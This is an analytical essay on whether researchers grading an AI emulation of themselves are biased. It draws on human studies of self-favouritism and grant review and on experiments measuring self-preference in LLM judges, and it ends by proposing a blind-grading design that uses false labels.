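Blind review could increase a researcher's bias toward her own emulation, because she would no longer mark it down out of modesty but would still favour work that seemed like her own. Suppose she gives her emulation's memo half a point too much when its name is on it, one point too much when she has no idea who wrote it, and two points too much when she half-suspects. Most researchers would probably half-suspect a memo that used their favourite examples, so hiding the name would probably raise the bias from half a point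 to two points.

The accent experiment doesn't support this idea. Women who heard more of themselves in their disguised voices didn't grade those voices detectably better, and leaving out the three who reported recognising themselves didn't change the results. But Mitterer and colleagues weren't testing Huntley's account, and too few women fully recognised themselves to show whether recognition makes people more modest. A laboratory could test the idea by asking the researcher, after each grade, how likely she thinks it is that her emulation wrote the memo.

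Wippler-De Bruin suspected that if people recognise their own work without being aware of it, calling these judgments "unrecognised" is misleading. The same doubt applies to calling a review blind just because the reviewer can't name the author.

She had hoped the effect would help diagnose personality, and predicted that it would be related to extraversion, but she found no clear linear relationship, only a hint of a curved one. So she found no simple way to predict who will be generous to their own unrecognised work and who will be harsh. This is a problem for a laboratory, which has only one original researcher for each emulation. If it took a point off that researcher's grades to correct for the average bias, and the researcher happened to be one of the harsh ones, the correction would make the grades less accurate.

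### From accents to arguments

Wolff's participants described a person's character and the voice studies measured attractiveness, and neither has a right answer. The accent experiment is closer to grading research because the speakers had a standard to aim at, and the trained listeners mostly agreed about who met it, with their scores correlating at about 0.8. In conceptual research, even co-authors often disagree about which of their papers is better, so a grader has more room to choose a standard that suits her.

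But the women graded each sentence within seconds, mostly on how it sounded. A researcher can take an hour over a memo, write down its premises and look for a counterexample. This should reduce any bias from a vague sense that the memo is good. It would help less in catching errors she shares with the emulation.

Research is also harder to disguise than a voice. Mitterer and colleagues could change the pitch of a woman's voice because pitch had nothing to do with how well she pronounced English. An editor could remove a researcher's favourite phrases from a memo, but the researcher might still recognise its main idea, which the editor can't remove because the researcher is supposed to grade it.

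In almost all of these experiments, graders favoured their own work. The women had spoken the sentences, even if they didn't know it, whereas an emulation's memo is text the researcher never produced. Only the likeness result in the accent experiment concerns other people's work that resembled the grader's, and it comes from 24 women who each judged three other voices.

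## Do blind graders favour other people's work that resembles their own?

A researcher grading her emulation's memos didn't write them. If graders favour only their own work, hiding the source might therefore be enough to get a fair grade from her. It won't be enough if graders also favour strangers' work that resembles their own.

The disguised-accent experiment gave a little evidence that blind graders favour other people's work when it resembles their own. Experiments on advice and studies of grant review are much larger, but nobody designed them to answer this question, and the grant studies seem to contradict each other.

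### Why likeness might raise a grade

People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. Psychologists have shown this mere-exposure effect mostly with simple material such as shapes, faces and made-up words. A researcher has encountered her own framework thousands of times, so she might favour any memo that uses it. That would be a bias, because how often she has seen an idea has nothing to do with whether it is right.

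Familiar reasoning is also easier to follow, and people tend to take ease as a sign of truth. If two memos make the same argument, a researcher will probably be more convinced by the one in her own notation than by one in unfamiliar notation that takes her longer to read and leaves her unsure about some of the steps. Sometimes this reaction is reasonable, because muddled arguments are also hard to follow and deserve a lower grade. But she can't easily tell whether a memo is hard because it is muddled or because its author thinks differently from her. Ease could also lower a memo's grade, since she can check an argument more thoroughly when she follows it easily. Experimenters can test the effect of familiarity more directly with an AI judge, because they can measure how familiar a text is to it.

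A grader also needs some idea of what good work looks like, and her own work is the nearest example. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, quotes a neurotoxicologist who reviewed for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and admitted to thinking that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

A researcher can be justified in using her own approach as the standard. If she has tried four methods and kept one, she has evidence that it works better than the others, and it would be foolish to ignore that evidence when grading a memo. If her approach is good, memos that resemble her work will tend to be better than average. But she would apply the same standard if her approach were bad.

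### Opinions close to one's own

Psychologists who study advice usually ask people for a numerical estimate, show them other people's estimates, and let them revise their own. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, asked 170 students for the dates of 24 historical events. For each event, students then saw their own answer again, along with two, four or eight answers from other students, and gave a final answer. They earned a bonus for accuracy.

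The students kept their first answer about 40% of the time, although fewer than 5% of those answers were correct. Yaniv and Milyavsky then looked for a simple rule that would reproduce the final answers. When students received four or eight pieces of advice, the best-fitting rule was to drop the one or two opinions furthest from the student's own and average the rest.

Suppose a student thinks an event happened in 1900, and four others say 1800, 1830, 1840 and 1850. If she drops the answer furthest from hers, 1800, the average of the remaining four is 1855. But her own answer is the furthest from the others, and if she dropped that instead, the average would be 1830.

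Dropping an unusual opinion is often sensible. The most accurate rules in the experiment either removed the opinions furthest from the group as a whole or took the middle opinion, which limits the influence of extreme ones. Similarly, a researcher has some reason to doubt a memo whose conclusion almost no competent person accepts, but less reason to doubt one just because she doesn't accept its conclusion herself.

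In a second experiment, Yaniv and Milyavsky gave 75 people two invented pieces of advice for each question, one close to the person's own estimate and one further away. People gave their own estimates an average weight of 0.71, compared with 0.33 if they had counted all three opinions equally. The single opinion that best predicted each person's final answers was their own estimate in 71% of cases, the near advice in 28% and the far advice in 1%. People who knew more about the subject gave their own estimates more weight (0.83) than people who knew less (0.60). This is partly reasonable, because their estimates were better. The evidence on near and far advice is less clear for people who knew less, since by one measure they used the far advice more.

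*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011) compared people revising an estimate they knew was their own with people combining estimates made by others. Those revising often ignored advice, while those combining averaged the estimates, even though both groups received the same feedback about past accuracy. A researcher grading unsigned memos may not weigh them as evenly as the second group did, because she has her own opinion about the subject even if none of the memos is hers.

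Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested a similar situation. They asked 89 students to estimate the calories in 20 foods, and for each food showed them six estimates by other people. The students did not have to give their own estimate first. About half of them knew what the food was. The others saw only a letter, such as "D", so they had no basis for an opinion of their own.

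| | Knew the food | Saw only a letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error of the student's answer (calories) | 76.0 | 66.1 |
| Average error of a plain average of the six estimates | 53.6 | 54.8 |
| Distance between the student's answer and the plain average | 69.4 | 43.4 |
| Confidence in being within 15% of the truth | 56% | 48% |

Knowing the food made students less accurate and more confident. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel think these students formed an opinion without being asked, then gave more weight to the estimates near it. If so, people favour other people's opinions that resemble their own even when nobody has asked what they think.

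However, they inferred this from the uneven weighting and didn't measure how close each estimate was to the student's opinion. A student who thinks an orange has 100 calories might trust the advisers who said 90 and 84 and ignore the one who said 320. Or she might ignore all six advisers and write 100. Either could move her answer away from the average, but she favours other people's estimates only in the first case. The difference matters because a researcher who grades memos can't submit her own instead. In a sharper test, people would rate or rank the six estimates, and the researchers would compare the results with opinions those people had recorded weeks earlier.

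In another experiment, students estimated the calories in foods identified only by a letter, and then learned what the foods were. They changed about 80% of their answers, yet they were still more accurate than students who had known the foods from the start, with an average error of 66.2 calories against 78.2. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from forming an opinion before seeing other people's estimates. A researcher has had opinions about her own subject for years, so she can't put off forming them.

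Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel attribute the extra weight people give their own opinions to the fact that they can recall their own reasons but not a stranger's. This would favour an emulation even under blind review. If a memo argues as the researcher does, a brief mention of a point is enough to remind her of the whole case for it, whereas a stranger has to write the whole case out.

Another explanation is that people think their own opinions are better. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel acknowledge that some of the data in Harvey and Harries (2004), *Effects of judges' forecasting on their later combination of forecasts*, fit this explanation. But Soll and Mannes compared the two explanations and found that neither adequately accounts for the extra weight people give their own opinions. It therefore isn't clear which features of a memo would trigger the same favouritism.

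Estimating calories is also very different from reviewing research. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments with 369 evaluators from seven universities, who scored research projects, saw other evaluators' scores, and could then change their own. Intellectual closeness to the other evaluators made no measurable difference. Evaluators were more likely to lower their scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones. But the result on closeness concerns the people who held the opinions, and a researcher could respect a colleague from another field and still dislike a memo that contradicts her.

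### Reviewers and their own fields

Grant reviewers judge whole research projects, some of which resemble their own work more than others. Li studied 93,558 applications to the NIH. Committees of about 30 scientists scored them, knowing who had written each one. Li counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Reviewers cite good scientists more often, so simply comparing related and unrelated applicants would not separate favouritism from merit. Li therefore compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members read more of the applications and have more influence than temporary members. She measured quality by counting citations to papers the applicant published on the same topic at about the time of the review, which she could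 do even for applications the NIH had rejected.

Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. Li attributes 0.5 points of this increase to bias, because that part didn't depend on the application's quality. Improving an application's quality by about a quarter of a standard deviation would have had the same effect.

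But related reviewers were also better judges. For every 100 citations the research later received, the chance of funding rose by 0.67 points when no permanent member was related to the applicant and by 1.09 points when at least one was. Li estimates that if committees had treated related applicants like everyone else, the research they funded would have received 2% to 3% fewer citations. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

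The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) suggests two reasons why reviewers favour research similar to their own. They might want more money and attention for their area, which would be self-serving, or they might unconsciously value similar research because that kind of work interests them, which would be egocentric. Hiding applicants' names would remove neither bias, because reviewers can still recognise their own area from the proposal.

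Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, did hide the names and found the opposite. They helped an American medical school run a competition for research ideas on endocrine disease, which affects the body's hormones, and received 150 proposals of about six pages each. The school recruited 142 of its most accomplished researchers as evaluators, about a third of whom had published on the disease. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact.

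A librarian tagged every proposal with standard subject keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues measured how much these overlapped with the keywords of each evaluator's own papers. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. After adjusting for each proposal's quality and each evaluator's generosity, the proposals closest to an evaluator's work scored 0.86 points lower than the most distant ones. The standard error was 0.33, so the true gap is probably between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

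Boudreau and colleagues think experts gave lower scores because they noticed more flaws. They also considered whether evaluators were trying to hold back their rivals. If so, evaluators should have marked down proposals very close to their own work the most, but scores fell steadily as the overlap grew. The Scientist's *Tough Crowd* describes another study, by Stephen Gallo and coauthors, in which the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew the field best.

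Both results can be right, partly because the studies measured different kinds of closeness. Overlapping keywords show that two people work on the same subject. Two researchers who study deception in AI systems would share most of their keywords even if each thought the other's method was worthless. A citation more often means that the reviewer found the work useful. Li's reviewers also saw the applicants' names, so some of the favouritism could have come from knowing or admiring the applicant.

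The results of both studies are also consistent with experts noticing more than other reviewers do. Suppose a memo would deserve an 8 without its four flaws, each of which should lower its grade by half a point, so it deserves a 6. The table shows what four graders might give it.

| Grader | Flaws noticed | Bonus for liking the approach | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone from another field | 1 | 0 | 7.5 |
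| Expert who works on the same subject in a different way | 3 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Expert who favours the memo's approach | 3 | 1 | 7.5 |
| The researcher whose emulation wrote it | 1 | 1 | 8.5 |

Suppose a researcher and two expert colleagues grade an emulation of her. The colleague who takes a different approach is the harshest, as in Boudreau and colleagues' competition. The colleague who favours her approach notices the same flaws but gives a point more, as Li's results suggest. Although the researcher is also an expert, she misses two of those flaws because the emulation learned them from her. Experts' severity towards work in their own subject may therefore not protect a laboratory from her bias.

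Boudreau and colleagues also found that evaluators gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, meaning those with the largest share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a published paper. They adjusted for many features of the proposals and their authors, but they couldn't assign novelty at random, so some of these proposals may have deserved their low scores. They suspect that experts misjudge ideas that don't fit what they already know. If that is right, a researcher might prefer an emulation that rearranges her published ideas in predictable ways to one that uses them in unfamiliar ways.

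The evidence suggests that graders don't give higher grades to memos on their own subject, and may give them lower ones. They probably do favour memos that reflect their opinions or approach, but nobody has shown this for blind grading of whole arguments.

### Choosing the best of ten memos

A biased grade can still be good enough to choose with. When the memos are unsigned, the label effect drops out of the formula for a researcher's grade, which becomes

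$$g = q + \rho S + e$$

where $q$ is quality, $\rho S$ is the effect of resemblance and $e$ is noise. Assume that quality has a spread (standard deviation) of 1, that resemblance is unrelated to quality, that both follow a bell curve, and that there is no noise. If $s$ is the spread of the resemblance term $\rho S$, then

$$\text{correlation between grade and quality} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s^2}}$$

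The best of ten memos is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one. A laboratory that picks the memo with the highest grade gets this gain multiplied by the correlation between grade and quality.

| Spread of the resemblance term | Correlation between grade and quality | Gain in quality from picking the top grade | Gain in resemblance, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
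| 0 | 1 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.38 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

A moderate bias does little harm to a single choice. If the bias has a spread of 0.5, the laboratory loses about 10% of the possible gain. Even if resemblance affects the grade as much as quality does, the laboratory loses about 30%.

Nobody knows the spread for researchers grading memos. The bias Li found equalled about a quarter of a standard deviation of quality, and a spread of 0.25 would reduce the gain only from 1.54 to 1.49. But Li measured how one more related member affected a whole committee's decision. When a researcher grades alone, no other members dilute her preferences, so they could have a larger effect.

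Resemblance harms the choice only when it varies between memos. If all ten memos resemble her equally, the bias cancels out and the best memo still wins. In the original example, her emulation wrote four of the ten memos. Suppose $\rho$ is 2, the emulation's memos have a resemblance of 0.8, and the other six have a resemblance of 0.3. Each of the emulation's memos then gets one point more than the others from resemblance, which makes the spread of the resemblance term about 0.5. If all the writers are equally good, one of the emulation's memos should come first 40% of the time, but one will do so about 79% of the time. The laboratory would still get a fairly good memo, but it would be badly wrong to conclude that the emulation was better than her colleagues.

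Noise with a spread of 1 would reduce the gain in quality as much as a resemblance term with a spread of 1. But a laboratory can reduce noise by having the researcher grade the same memos again a month later and averaging the two sets of grades. Her preference for her own approach probably wouldn't have changed, so averaging wouldn't remove it.

Assuming that resemblance is unrelated to quality underrates a good researcher as a grader. If the two correlate at 0.5, a resemblance term with a spread of 1 leaves a gain of 1.33 instead of 1.09, because memos more like hers also tend to be better. If the correlation is −0.5, the gain falls to 0.77. A negative correlation is most likely when some memos are better than anything she could write, since those memos must differ from hers.

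### Why repeated selection drifts

The bias matters more if the laboratory repeats the process. Suppose it makes ten variants of the emulation, keeps the one whose memos she grades highest, makes ten variants of that one, and so on. In the first round, most of the improvement in her grades comes from quality. But quality is likely to become harder to improve once the obvious mistakes are gone, because better memos then require better ideas, while the laboratory can make memos sound more like her just by using more of her writing. The table shows the results of one round as the variants differ less in quality and the spread of the resemblance term stays at 0.5.

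| Spread of quality among the variants | Rise in the winner's grade | Part due to quality | Part due to resemblance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

The researcher's grades rise in every round, but she can't tell from them that four fifths of the latest improvement comes from closer resemblance to her own work. The share is that large because the variants no longer differ much in anything else, though her bias hasn't changed.

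Training a model directly on her grades would have a similar effect. The training strengthens whatever raises the grade, especially what the model can learn easily, such as her favourite examples, her terms and the order in which she makes her points. With $\rho$ at 2, even a memo that resembles hers completely gains only two points from the resemblance, but that is enough to change her choice between good memos that differ by half a point.

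Selection can also discourage competitors. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li points out that a researcher who expects the NIH to be biased against her field may put less work into her application. Colleagues whose memos kept losing to an emulation might likewise stop trying, and their next memos would then actually be worse than the emulation's.

### When the laboratory wants resemblance

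A defender of these grades could say that a test of fidelity should reward resemblance. If the laboratory wants to know how the researcher would answer a question while she is away, it needs the emulation that is most like her, even in her mistakes. The same is true if it wants copies of her because of her track record and doesn't trust anyone to improve on her.

The defence fails when she grades quality, because the laboratory can't then separate quality from resemblance in the grade. A memo graded 8 could deserve an 8 and be nothing like her work, or it could deserve a 6 and get two points for resemblance. The first memo might be worth acting on, while the second might be a good imitation.

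A grade that rises with resemblance can mislead even as a measure of fidelity, because readers don't always notice the kind of resemblance that matters. Suppose a memo uses the researcher's framework and her favourite example to argue that a safety test is reliable. It sounds like her, so she gives it a 9. If she had spent a week on the question, she might have found a problem with the test and argued the opposite. The memo would then have low fidelity, but she could discover this only by doing that work.

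She might also prefer an emulation that exaggerates her habits. Suppose she uses her favourite framework in six of every ten memos, because it doesn't suit the other four questions. One emulation also uses it six times in ten, and another uses it every time. If she grades the memos one at a time and favours those that use the framework, the second emulation will get the higher average, although the first is the better copy. To notice the difference, she would have to look at each emulation's ten memos together and ask whether she would have written that set.

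## What do experiments with AI judges show about the same bias?

The causes of a generous grade are hard to separate in people. Someone who wrote a text usually remembers writing it, whatever name an experimenter puts on it, and nobody can measure exactly how familiar the wording is to them. Both problems are smaller with an AI judge, a language model used to grade or compare texts. An experimenter can label a model's own answer as another model's, or the reverse, and the model has no memory of which one it wrote. The experimenter can also calculate how predictable a text is to the model and repeat a comparison thousands of times without the judge learning from earlier rounds.

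The comparison with researchers is only an analogy. A text counts as a model's "own" if the same model produced it, and a model "prefers" a text if it picks it more often or scores it higher. Neither word implies that the model has a self. Language models also learn from human writing, so they may have picked up some human biases by imitation. Experiments on AI judges can therefore show which causes of the bias are possible and how to tell them apart, but not how strong each cause is in a researcher.

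### Recognition or predictability?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by the other models and by people. The models tended to favour their own, which researchers call self-preference. When two models compared the same pairs of summaries, their rates of preferring their own added up to more than 100%, which couldn't happen if both had judged every pair correctly.

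GPT-4 also picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. To test whether recognition leads to preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. The better a model became at this, the more it favoured them. But the training could have changed the models in other ways, and without human grades the researchers could not tell how much of the preference was due to some summaries being better.

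Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler cause. They measured each answer's perplexity, which is low when the text is predictable to the model, and compared the models' choices with people's votes on the same pairs of answers. Four of the six models in this test favoured predictable answers more strongly than the human voters did. This preference was about as strong when another model had written the answer. On this account, a model favours its own text only because that text is especially predictable to it, so self-preference would be a resemblance effect.

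### A taste that models share

If models favour predictable text, they might favour one another's writing as well as their own. Żatuchin (2026) tested this in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* by re-analysing an experiment by Laurito and colleagues. In the experiment, five models and some people wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same models then chose between a human description and an AI one, without being told which was which. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

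Every model judged every model's text, so Żatuchin could check whether each model chose its own descriptions more often than the other models chose them. If GPT-4 had been the only judge, the results would have suggested that it strongly preferred its own writing. The accent experiment used the same logic. The table shows how often the judge chose the AI description over the human one.

| Subject | Judge had written the AI description | Another model had written it | Difference in points |
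| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 |
| Research papers | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 |

Across all three subjects, the difference was 1.9 points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a true difference of five points, so a large preference for a model's own writing is unlikely here, though a small one is possible. All five models were released by 2024. Żatuchin discloses running a company with a commercial interest in the question, but the data are public and came from other researchers.

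Żatuchin found a different result in data from Tan and colleagues (2024), who gave four models questions, each with two background passages, one retrieved from a document collection and one written by a model. The models leaned towards their own passages 14.8 points more than towards other models' passages. But Żatuchin points out that a model's own passage repeats the answer the model would have given anyway, so a preference for its own text can't be separated from agreement with the content. The same problem arises when a researcher reads her emulation's memo, which will often state what she already believes.

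### When a preference is earned

An AI judge that writes better answers than other models should score its own answers higher. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) warn in *Play Favorites* that comparing a judge's scores for its own and others' answers, without also measuring the quality of those answers, can make an unbiased judge look biased.

Suppose model A compares its answers with model B's on 100 questions and picks its own 60 times. If a trusted grader finds that A's answers were better on exactly those 60 questions and B's were better on the other 40, then A judged every question correctly and its preference for its own answers was justified. Someone who assumed the two models were equally good would see a 10-point bias, but correcting for it by taking 10 wins away from A would make the result less accurate. If A's answers had been better on only 45 questions, at least 15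 of its 60 votes for itself would have been wrong.

The totals can match even when the judge is inaccurate. Model A might wrongly pick 10 of its worse answers and wrongly reject 10 of its better ones, and it would still give itself 60 votes. Researchers therefore have to compare the judge's choices with the trusted grades on each question, as well as in total.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, ran the comparison of totals on real models. Each judge compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 500 questions, and a majority vote of three other models served as the trusted grade.

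| Judge | Picked its own answer | Trusted grade favoured that model's answer | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 52.3% | 54.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.8% | 60.2% | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.8% | 49.0% | +4.8 |

The judge that picked its own answers most often had only a small unearned preference for them, equal to 13 of the 500 questions, or 2.6 percentage points. Some small models did far worse, including Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which picked its own answers 41.7 points too often. But the reference grades used to measure this bias agreed with human graders on only 74 of 100 comparisons, so differences of two or three points could easily come from errors in those grades.

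The size of a bias also depends on how it is measured. Wataoka and colleagues reported a large bias in GPT-4. It agreed with human voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer, a gap of 52 points. In the same comparisons, GPT-4 picked its own answer 89.9% of the time and the voters picked GPT-4's answer 87.6% of the time, a difference of 2.3 points. Both figures are correct, and the second is much smaller because voters usually preferred GPT-4's answer, which left few cases where it could favor itself against their judgment.

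This matters for a laboratory because a researcher could be right about how often her emulation beats her colleagues and still miss most of the cases where it does worse. Her grades would then help the laboratory compare the emulation with her colleagues, but not find its bad memos.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

No panel of graders is needed when a computer can check the answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers in maths, factual knowledge and programming with those of seven other models. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When either of the two strongest judges picked its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was right at least 95% of the time.

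But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time on maths problems and 73% of the time on factual questions. These figures are compatible with the first result because the model was seldom wrong when its rival was right. Suppose a judge is right on 96 of 100 problems and its rival is right on the other four. If the judge picks its own answer on all 96 and on three of the other four, 96 of its 99 votes for itself are correct, but it has missed three of its four mistakes.

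Even those three votes may not reflect favouritism. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the correct solution, much as Kruger and Dunning argued about people. It might then mistake any plausible wrong answer for a correct one, whoever wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested AI judges for self-preference by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On factual questions where the rival answer was right, for example, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers an average 65% probability of being better. It gave other models' wrong answers about 42%. Only the 23-point difference is evidence of self-preference, and it comes from just 58 questions.

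Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to experiments from four earlier papers, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. In a repeat of the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged their own inferior summaries more harshly than those of other models, by 18 to 23 points. That result depends on GPT-5's judgments about which summaries were inferior, but it weakens the original evidence that models favour their own summaries because they recognise them.

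The control changes the explanation of the error, but the judge is still wrong, as a researcher is when she approves a mistake she shares with her emulation.

More careful grading might reduce the bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models picked their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning before deciding. Roytburg and colleagues found less consistent benefits with their control, and reasoning tended to increase self-preference on factual questions. A grader who reasons at length from a mistaken belief can become more confident in it.

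### Rewriting the answers in one style

Some of the unearned preference comes from style. Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous", then repeated the comparison. Llama-3.1-8B's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell from 8.4 to 5.9. In two larger models, which started with less bias, it fell from 3.3 to 1.4 and from 2.0 to 1.2. The reductions ranged from 30% to 61%.

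The rest could come from the content of the answers, from traces of style that survived the rewriting, or from errors in the trusted grades. The rewriting might also have changed the content slightly. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked that a text-comparison model represented the original and rewritten answers similarly, which suggests that the subject matter stayed the same. But this check could miss a dropped qualification or a reversed inequality, either of which could ruin a research argument.

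### The effect of the word "own"

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They gave ten recent models a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters, and had each model choose the 20 most useful for a story. Each model did this 30 times. The models then graded the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Each model's choices followed a recognisable pattern, and a simple program could match a selection to its model about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

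When the selections had no labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by more than a point, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, Chae and colleagues found a self-preference of 0.18 points. This preference disappeared when they left out two judges that gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores. They also found no reliable self-preference on average when they kept all ten judges but let the bias differ between them.

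Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity can't be the main cause of self-preference in this task, because a model's own choices should seem familiar to it. But Wataoka and colleagues attributed self-preference to predictable wording, and every selection in Chae and colleagues' task used the same prewritten sentences. Both findings could be right if judges favour familiar phrasing more than familiar choices.

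Chae and colleagues labelled some selections as "your own selection" and others as the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. Judges gave the same selection 0.43 points more when it was labelled as their own. The actual source made no detectable difference. Compared with their unlabelled grades, six of the ten judges both raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered scores, while Claude Opus 4.7 only raised them.

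Both labels attribute the work to an AI, so this experiment isolates $b$ from the earlier formula, the part of the label effect that comes from learning that the work is one's own rather than another AI's.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 AI-written research proposals, all rewritten in a common style and graded from 1 to 10. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall grade by 0.20 points and its novelty grade by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility grade by 0.12. If researchers reacted similarly, a laboratory would have to correct their grades separately for each criterion instead of subtracting the same number from all of them.

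### How consistent is self-preference?

Studies that control for answer quality suggest that self-preference is often small, but they don't rule it out. Żatuchin cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues (2026) in which 20 judges compared pairs of equally good answers. Eight judges favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. *UDA* (2025) reports biases from −38% to +90% on one set of questions, so some models markedly underrated their own answers. By contrast, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that all the judges tested, which handle images as well as text, favoured their own output.

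Because the judges vary this much, their average bias is a poor guide to the bias of any one judge. An average near zero could mean that all the judges are fair, or that half are too generous and half too harsh.

A researcher grading her emulation also differs from a model grading its own text, because she did not write the memo. A closer comparison is a model grading the output of a related model, such as another from the same developer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters*, using judges that never saw their own output. According to Żatuchin, they found that judges favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points after adjusting for differences between the families being judged. Żatuchin's own analysis found no such preference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but one pair of related models is too few to settle the question.

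Related models often share training data, habits of style and mistakes, and any of these could lead a model to favour the output of others in its family. An emulation shares all three with the researcher it imitates, because it is trained on her writings. The results on related models therefore give some reason to expect her to favour its memos even when their source is hidden, though they don't show which shared feature would be responsible.

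### What carries over to a researcher

The experiments separate three reasons why a grader might prefer her own work, which are its label, its style, and its being better. An experimenter can use the same methods on a human researcher by showing her one memo under two labels, rewriting memos in a common style, or comparing her grades with a trusted reference. But the sizes of the effects don't carry over to people. A label that raises the grades a language model gives by 0.43 points might add two points to one researcher's grades and nothing to another's.

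AI judges also have no career or reputation to protect, yet they show a label effect, so finding one in a researcher wouldn't prove that she was vain. But she has a stake in how well her emulation does, so she could have selfish motives as well, and these might grow as more depends on her grades.

AI judges and researchers also differ in what they remember. A model that grades its own answer in a new session has no record of writing it. The researcher didn't write her emulation's memo either, but she may remember the two years she spent on the idea it defends, the reviewers who rejected the idea and the colleague who said it would never work. She would still have those memories if an experimenter took her name off the memo.

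## How can a blind review separate quality from self-bias?

A laboratory can compare a researcher's grades with those of colleagues who don't share her history with an idea, since it can't make her forget that history. One colleague isn't enough. If he gives her emulation's memos a 6 and she gives them an 8, he may be a harsh grader, or she may be generous to everyone. The laboratory also needs to know how both of them grade other work, which is easiest to learn when several researchers each have an emulation.

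### Everyone grades everyone's emulation

Suppose four researchers with similar expertise, A, B, C and D, each have an emulation. The laboratory puts the same 20 questions to all four emulations, so none gets an easier set, and all four researchers grade the resulting 80 memos from 0 to 10. Each researcher is the original for one emulation and a matched peer for the other three. A matched peer is a grader of similar expertise whom the emulation doesn't imitate.

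The laboratory randomly picks ten memos from each emulation and shows them without labels. The other 40 carry labels such as "written by A's emulation". Half of these labels are false, and every grader sees the same label on a given memo. The laboratory should also mix in a few memos written by people, so that graders can't assume an AI wrote every unlabelled one.

The label effect for A comes from the ten memos that carry her label, five of them truthfully. The laboratory compares these with unlabelled memos in the same mix, half from A's emulation and half from the others:

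$$\text{label effect} = (\text{A's labelled} - \text{A's unlabelled}) - (\text{peers' labelled} - \text{peers' unlabelled})$$

Suppose A gives the labelled memos 7.25 on average and the unlabelled ones 6.75, while her peers give them 5.95 and 6.25. A's grades are 0.5 points higher with the label and her peers' are 0.3 points lower, so the label effect is $0.5 - (-0.3) = 0.8$ points. A's grades alone would put it at only 0.5. Her peers may have marked the labelled memos down because they learned from the label that an AI wrote them, and A had the same reason to mark them down. If the labelled memos happened to be worse than the unlabelled ones, subtracting the peers' change also corrects for that difference in quality.

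False labels matter because when A grades a correctly labeled memo from her own emulation, she could be responding to either the label or the ideas. If she grades a memo from B's emulation higher when it is labeled as her emulation's, her own ideas can't explain the difference. But false labels work only if graders believe them, and A may notice that a memo labeled as her emulation's argues like B. The researchers should also agree beforehand to an experiment in which some labels are false, and knowing this could make them take every label less seriously. The experiment would then underestimate how much labels affect grades in ordinary use.

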